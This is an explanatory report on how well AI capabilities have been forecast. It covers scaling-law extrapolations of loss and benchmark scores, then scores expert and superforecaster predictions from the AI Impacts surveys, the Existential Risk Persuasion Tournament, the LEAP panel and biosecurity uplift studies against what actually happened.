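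The three researchers tested this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that gave credit for nearly correct answers, and the sudden jumps became smooth curves. Larger sets of test questions also showed that the small models had been getting a few sums right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the right option highest. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

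Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual improvement. The reply made that explanation much more convincing, but the jump from 11% to 60% is still real for users who need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong token may not run, for example, and errors build up over the steps of a long task in much the same way. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also showed smooth improvement only after the larger models' results were known. A forecaster still has to predict how quickly the accuracy per token will rise.

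Smoother scoring rules do not remove every jump in performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even under smooth scoring. On some other tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls before it improves. Lourie and colleagues conclude from this literature that choosing a metric carefully reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it.

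### Forecasts of task scores from 2023 to 2025

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of how well GPT-4 would write short programs, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI recorded the prediction before training had finished. It fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, each trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, and OpenAI grouped them by difficulty. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the pass rate itself, since the logarithm changes smoothly even when passes are rare. The prediction was close for the group of problems shown in the report and nearly as good for most of the other groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

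Predicting across three tenfold increases in compute is impressive, but OpenAI had unusually good conditions for it. It controlled the training recipe, could train as many small models as it wanted, and left out the hardest problems, which its small models could not solve. The same report also describes a case where extrapolation failed. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a past bet without being swayed by how it turned out, earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

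Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests. The probability a model assigns to the right answer rises fairly smoothly with compute, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than the probability of each wrong answer. Suppose a small model assigns 30% to the right option and 20% to the most likely wrong one, and so gets the question right. A larger model might assign them 40% and 45%, and so get it wrong. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which scaling laws for overall loss don't cover.

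Most forecasters cannot train a series of small models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about a hundred public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Companies get different amounts of ability from the same compute, so a single curve from compute to score fits badly across all of them. Ruan and colleagues first reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to a few numbers, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those numbers to the score on a harder task. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of stronger ones well, including GPT-4's results on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over several steps. The approach predicts what else a model at a given level of general ability will probably be able to do, but not when a developer will reach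 that level.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models. The chosen method uses a model's release date to predict a general measure of ability, then uses that measure to predict scores on agent benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the paper predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87%, and agents with only simple supporting software would solve 54%. The best published score at that point was about 81%. The method doesn't use training compute, so it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace.

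Successful examples can give too favourable an impression if researchers mostly publish the curves that worked. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from earlier work and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. The others showed sudden jumps, reversals, noise or no trend. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different set of texts, could make a predictable task unpredictable. The models were small by the standards of 2025, and on some of the hardest tasks they may have been too weak to show any trend.

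### The best score that a compute budget can buy

Two models trained with the same compute can get very different scores if one has had much better post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted the best attainable score instead of the average. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, on six benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions.

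For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve, which they call a capability boundary, so that 98% of models at any level of training compute should score below it. They penalised a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve up to that level. For models trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary is 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

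To test whether the boundaries last, the team divided open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) into four periods between 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each boundary on one period and checked it against the next. The average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points. For example, about 96% of the newer models might fall below a curve that should have had 98% below it. This error measures the share of models below the curve, not the gap between predicted and actual scores.

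A flat line that ignores compute had a calibration error of 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped less than the S-shaped curve's small error suggests. The S-shaped curve did about 21% better than the flat line on a measure that also accounts for how far each score was from the curve or line. It was also better calibrated than a more flexible curve, which suggests that the more flexible curve was fitting noise.

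On four of the six benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning in words, the error from one period to the next stayed within 2 points. But in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary without using more compute. Zhang and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on tests of broad knowledge but far below it in mathematics and following instructions. Compute is therefore a better guide to what a model will know than to skills that post-training can improve greatly, which probably include carrying out a long plan.

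The team compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the test did not extrapolate to larger models. The later periods lasted three months each. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 500 times the 10²⁴ operations in the team's example. The small errors show that a boundary can stay accurate for three months among open-weight models. Predicting what a model ten times larger than any before it will do is much harder.

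### Looking for an ability before a model has it

A model that fails every problem in a test scores zero, however close it came to a solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tried to recover this lost information in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They gave the model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and recorded its predictions for the next token at every point in the text. A model that cannot solve an olympiad problem alone may still assign a high probability to the decisive step when given the steps before it.

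The method produces ten measurements at each token, such as whether the model ranked the expert's token first and how uncertain its prediction was. It then averages each measurement in eight ways, some of which give more weight to rare words or to points where the prediction was uncertain. This gives 80 candidate measures, or proxy metrics, from a single pass over each solution. The procedure takes little compute because the model does not have to generate any text.

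The team tried this on 18 reasoning models with between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, and on six difficult benchmarks. They chose the best combination of measures using four benchmarks, applied it to predict how the models would rank on the other two, and repeated this for all 15 ways of dividing the six. They scored the predictions with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the real one. The combined measures averaged 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure and 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text.

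In each trial, the team used a random 60% of the models to select the measures, then ranked all 18 models on benchmarks that were new to the method. So 0.81 is better evidence about new tasks than about new models. A correct ranking also doesn't predict the scores themselves, and a forecaster who knows that model A will beat model B still cannot say whether either will pass 50%.

Patel and colleagues came closer to a real forecast when they predicted a model's later accuracy from early stages of its own training. Their measures had roughly half the error of the alternatives over an 18-fold increase in compute, and many capability forecasts try to cover a similar increase. But the later model was the same network trained further with the same recipe, while a company's next model usually has a new recipe as well.

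The measures also helped choose training data. Using models with 4 million to 90 million parameters, the team ranked 25 collections of text by how well they would train a 1-billion-parameter model. The ranking was as good as one from testing small models directly on the tasks, and took about a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer can use such a result immediately, but the method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies rarely give outside forecasters for unreleased models.

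### How small the test models can be

Far more people could check a scaling law if very small models could reveal it. Earlier researchers had mostly concluded that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are unreliable for this purpose. Lourie and colleagues think these models seemed unreliable because they were poorly tuned. Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment to the network should be. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best achievable loss for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

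Researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. When they tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, the law did not appear reliably. It appeared with 64 settings but predicted the larger model poorly, and its predictions became accurate only with 256. Gradually reducing the size of the parameter updates during training also cut the squared error on the largest model by 98%. How the researchers counted parameters, which had long been disputed, made little difference.

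Even so, the team warns against using such laws to predict precise numbers, because small errors compound as the curve is extended. They recommend using small models for questions of direction, such as which of two network designs gains more from scale, and showed that this works for one design question that had taken the field years to settle.

These experiments predict loss, not abilities. To connect loss to abilities, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design, as long as they learned from the same data. That condition matters, since Patel and colleagues point to models with nearly identical loss and very different abilities. When developers change both the data and the post-training, there is little reason to expect models with the same loss to have the same abilities.

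### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders could test these ideas only on open models or on the few curves that companies published. On November 22, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki released the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress that companies could use when setting shared safety standards. The record covers 13 released models since GPT-3.5 and one internal model, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

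Pachocki reported a log-perplexity (the same thing as loss) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for the internal model in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast, but the newer line rests on only about nine months of models. The speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

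If training compute grows fivefold a year and *b* is 0.15, the scaling law predicts that avoidable loss will shrink by about 21% a year, so each year's fall should be slightly smaller than the one before. A sudden steepening means that compute began to grow much faster, the training recipe improved, or the measurement was wrong.

Several people have suggested problems with the measurement. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Ord also pointed out that newer models train on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared the perplexities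 of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and found that they agreed closely. This makes it less likely that testing on code exaggerates progress, though OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the open-weight models.

A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining for two years and then solved it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. On this account, the company applied a backlog of improvements all at once and had plenty of unused room to scale up, so the fast trend should slow once OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI is more optimistic, and Pachocki thought an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

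Anthropic's loss figures offer a partial check on OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026) published them on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. According to 机器之心, loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Techkoll reported that METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A similar bend at a second company makes a pure measurement error at OpenAI less likely and counts somewhat against explanations that apply only to OpenAI.

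### What a broken trend does to the method

The break shows that the training recipe can change quickly enough to make a fitted curve out of date. It does not disprove the scaling law, because both companies plotted loss against time, not compute. In an extreme example, the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight base model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). An improvement of that size gives a developer the same gain as a roughly fiftyfold increase in compute, without a larger training run.

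Training compute has already become a poor guide to which company has the best model. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, an older model.

The relationship between loss and ability has changed as well. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which the loss does not measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A forecaster who predicted GPT-4.5's loss perfectly and used the reasoning models' scores to estimate its ability would have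 placed it above o3, but it scored 12 points lower.

Ivanov estimated how fast this conversion changes. Among the 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year even when perplexity stayed the same. That was 52% of the rate of improvement among the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a year-old curve for predicting ability from loss will underestimate scores by about 7 points.

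Loss and measured ability have also begun improving faster at different times. The index began rising faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. When the loss began falling quickly in early 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching acceleration. Techkoll reported that METR researchers suggested a possible explanation in December, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays flat. If it is right, forecasters would need to predict two quantities instead of one.

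Loss remains useful inside a company. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss would become less informative if companies used it to limit development, as Pachocki suggested, because a developer can make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

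None of the tests on past models covers a change in training methods this large. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training would show up in their method as too many models above the boundary, a sign that the curve needs to be refitted. That sign is useful, but it appears only after the new models exist. A realistic forecast interval therefore has to allow for another such change before the next model arrives. Errors from periods without one, such as the 2.2 points for capability boundaries, are too small to use for this.

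Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Starting from the internal model's 0.732 in November 2026, OpenAI would get there in about two and a half to four months on the recent trend, or in about a year and a half to two and a half years on the older one. Pachocki based this expectation partly on a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. But the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

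## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments, scored

A fitted curve leaves out anything missing from its data, such as a training method nobody has tried yet. Human forecasters can allow for such things. Since 2016, researchers have asked several groups of people to forecast what AI will do, with dates and probabilities, and enough of those dates have passed to score some of the forecasts.

### The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022

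In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, emailed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About one in five replied, 352 in all. The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as the best humans, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a good essay for a high-school history class. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a well-funded laboratory could build a system for it within a year.

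In February 2023 an auditor compared the experts' median answers with what AI systems had publicly done. By the auditor's count, 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and the forecasts had implied about 9. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been 0.26 if the experts had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner, so they had judged the overall pace about right.

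The experts were worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 would happen, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. The experts had some knowledge of the order, since their score worsened to 0.31 when the auditor randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. But the benefit of this knowledge did little more than offset the risk of rating some milestones much more likely than others. The auditor rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which probably made the experts look slightly worse.

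The essayist Scott Alexander reached a similar verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly* by comparing dates. The median forecast was too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one milestone fell outside the experts' 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. Alexander counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, exactly when the experts expected it. The auditor did not, having found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks.

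Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and the same way of choosing experts. 740 people answered, 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016. By Alexander's count, nine milestones happened earlier than the median respondent expected and none happened late. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

AI had met some of the nine milestones before the survey began. An AI system called Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2025, although it could already do so in 2021. Grace had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match, and some respondents may have assumed that she meant something harder. ChatGPT provides a fairer test because it came out about three months after the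 survey closed. It met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that many respondents picked a wait that sounded reasonable and would have picked the same one in any year. Someone who always says "about six years" for a hard but possible task would have looked prescient in 2016 and foolish in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the median milestone's expected date moved three years later, which partly fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, luck accounts for much of the good score from 2016.

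Experienced forecasters have also found AI difficult. The analyst Vasco Grilo compared the community's forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus with a simple formula based only on how often similar events had happened before. According to Alexander, the forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on Grilo's scale across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

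### How the wording of a question shifts the answer

In the 2016 survey, Grace asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. After some questions about particular jobs, she asked the same about every occupation, and the median answer was 2138. Even if an occupation involves more than a list of separate tasks, that hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 77 years.

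Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a date or a probability. When Grace asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years away. When she asked for the probability that it would exist in 40 years, the median was 30%. Respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a US Top 40 song within ten years when asked for a date, but only a 27.5% chance when asked for a probability. But across the ten milestones the auditor checked, asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and no difference for three.

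Estimates of the probability of rare events depend even more on the format of the question. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study of human extinction, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled view and formed one on the spot. An expert who builds image-recognition programs may never have thought about when machines will be able to do every job. On such questions, wording alone could produce a difference of a decade or two between surveys.

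### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited people with more practice and gave them more time for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the others earned it on a public forecasting site. The participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

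By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and four of those 38 were about AI. Three concerned scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The probabilities in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Brier penalties treat each outcome as a yes-or-no question.

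| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' penalty | Superforecasters' penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

For the Olympiad, the experts' Brier penalty is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts gave the gold medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their penalty is only 0.12 lower, because the score depends on the distance between forecast and outcome, and both groups' forecasts were far from the outcome.

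Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The errors on the four questions are not independent, because all four depend on the same general progress in AI. Still, the forecasts show that a strong record of forecasting geopolitics did not keep the superforecasters from underestimating AI.

### Why the experts and superforecasters came out level

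Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate participant groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance.

One reason is that AI was only a small part of the tournament. The superforecasters' penalties on the four outcomes in the table total 0.94 more than the experts', which is about 0.025 per question when spread over 38 questions. Many of the other questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who gave such an event 2% received a penalty of 0.0004, and one who gave it 5% received a penalty of 0.0025, so these questions made little difference between forecasters' scores.

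The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better result there may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of AI.

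Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that even the median beat extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

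The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

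### A panel that answers every month

The same institute launched LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. It surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how they change their minds and who turns out to be right. Murphy and colleagues describe the first three surveys, which 339 experts took part in: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

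Each survey has five or six forecasting questions with background data. Nearly all the questions include a rule for settling the answer. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and accurate forecasts can earn further prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Experts who join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of those who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Another difference was that 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The main results hardly changed when Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, though reweighting can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

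The panel's most disputed question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can write a prize-worthy novel, finish years of research in days or weeks, and outperform any freelance software engineer. As with the question about lasting limitations, the experts forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030. The average expert's forecast was 23%, which the white paper first reported as the chance of the rapid scenario happening.

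*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how far an expert's probability of rapid progress can differ from their best forecast of the panel's vote. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 85% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would if it did not. The expert's best forecast is then that about 35% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%). The question came with several pages of scenario description, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, though it is not known how many others did.

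The institute corrected the text, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. It also defended the format, because an opinion about whether progress was "rapid" can't be scored objectively, while votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own view from how that panelist expects everyone else to vote. The critic replied that the institute should also have asked for the plain probability.

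Another complaint was that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. One of the panel's designers replied that "slow" was meant to cover anything slower too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The dispute affects one of the 18 questions, but it is the one most directly about the overall pace of progress.

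### The panel's short-term forecasts

LEAP's questions about benchmarks are much clearer, and several have had early answers. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 therefore reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early, and the institute will settle the 2026 question at 33% or higher.

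A reader pointed out that that result came from only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model that could solve 20% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. The forecast was too low, but one score on 15 problems is weak evidence of the size of the error.

The results in mathematics are similar. The median expert expected the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath to rise from 19% at the time of the survey to 75% by the end of 2030. The best systems at that time solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the much harder Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98% on Tier 4, so AI has almost certainly passed the 2030 forecast for the easier tiers.

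In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon METR would measure at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

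The experts' longer-term forecast, an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, is harder to understand. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, as does going from 3.4 to 8, but they expected the first step to take about eight months and the second as long as four years. Some may have expected progress to slow sharply. Others may have answered each question separately, much as Grace's respondents seem to have done.

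Early results like these make a panel look more pessimistic than it may be, because a forecast that was too low is proved wrong as soon as AI passes the threshold, while one that was too high stays open until its deadline. The panel can't be scored fairly until the deadlines pass, although the early misses are so large that the benchmark forecasts are unlikely to prove too high on average.

Between 2025 and 2026, the panelists somewhat raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

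### The forecast for a Millennium Prize problem

In its second survey, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time of the survey. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040.

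On November 20, 2026, about 14 months after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software and its library of mathematics endorsed it the next day.

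A 60% chance of a solution within 15 years means a 40% chance of no solution in that time. If the chance is the same every year, the probability of going one year without a solution is 0.4^(1/15), or about 0.94. The chance of a solution is therefore about 6% per year, and about 7% within the first 14 months.

The early proof does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, and a forecast of 60% by 2040 allows some chance of success in every year, including the first. But the proof is evidence in favour of forecasters who gave an early solution a higher probability. The most confident tenth of experts gave at least 44.5% for the end of 2027, more than four times the median. Given the benchmark results as well, the most likely explanation is that the median expert underestimated how fast AI was improving at mathematics.

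Neither the optimists' nor the pessimists' reasons held up well. Many optimists relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. That problem later turned out to be about fluid flow, while the November proof solved a different one and came from another company. Some pessimists argued that language models could not produce the deep new ideas such problems need. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

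The panel's question still may not resolve "yes" by its first deadline. The rule requires credible reports from the Clay Institute of a solution. If people found it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably necessary. The Clay Institute called the proof historic but said that computer checking alone does not meet its prize rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must win broad acceptance.

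The prize rules also require at least two years between publication and an award, and for the only problem solved before LEAP began, the gap was more than seven years. Several pessimists cited this delay to justify low forecasts for 2027 and 2030, though the question concerns only whether the institute has reported a solution, not whether it has awarded the prize. If the institute reports a solution by the end of 2027, and the five mathematicians agree, the median forecast of 10% will have a squared error of 0.81. If the report comes later, the error will be only 0.01, even though the proof existed more than a year before the deadline.

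### Forecasts of dangerous abilities in biology

Forecasts about dangerous abilities can affect safety rules, so errors in either direction matter more. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced general forecasters. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

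The experts also estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Since AI met that condition years earlier than most of them expected, the 0.3% was too low by their own reasoning. But one year's events won't show which estimate was better. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, the Brier penalty will be below 0.001 for either.

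Later evidence suggested the opposite. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use several AI models from mid-2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 people forecast how many beginners would complete all three main tasks.

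| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five beginners in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped. With so few successes, the true success rate in the AI group could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Even the top of that range is less than half the median forecast of 27%. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, but the forecaster groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance.

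After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

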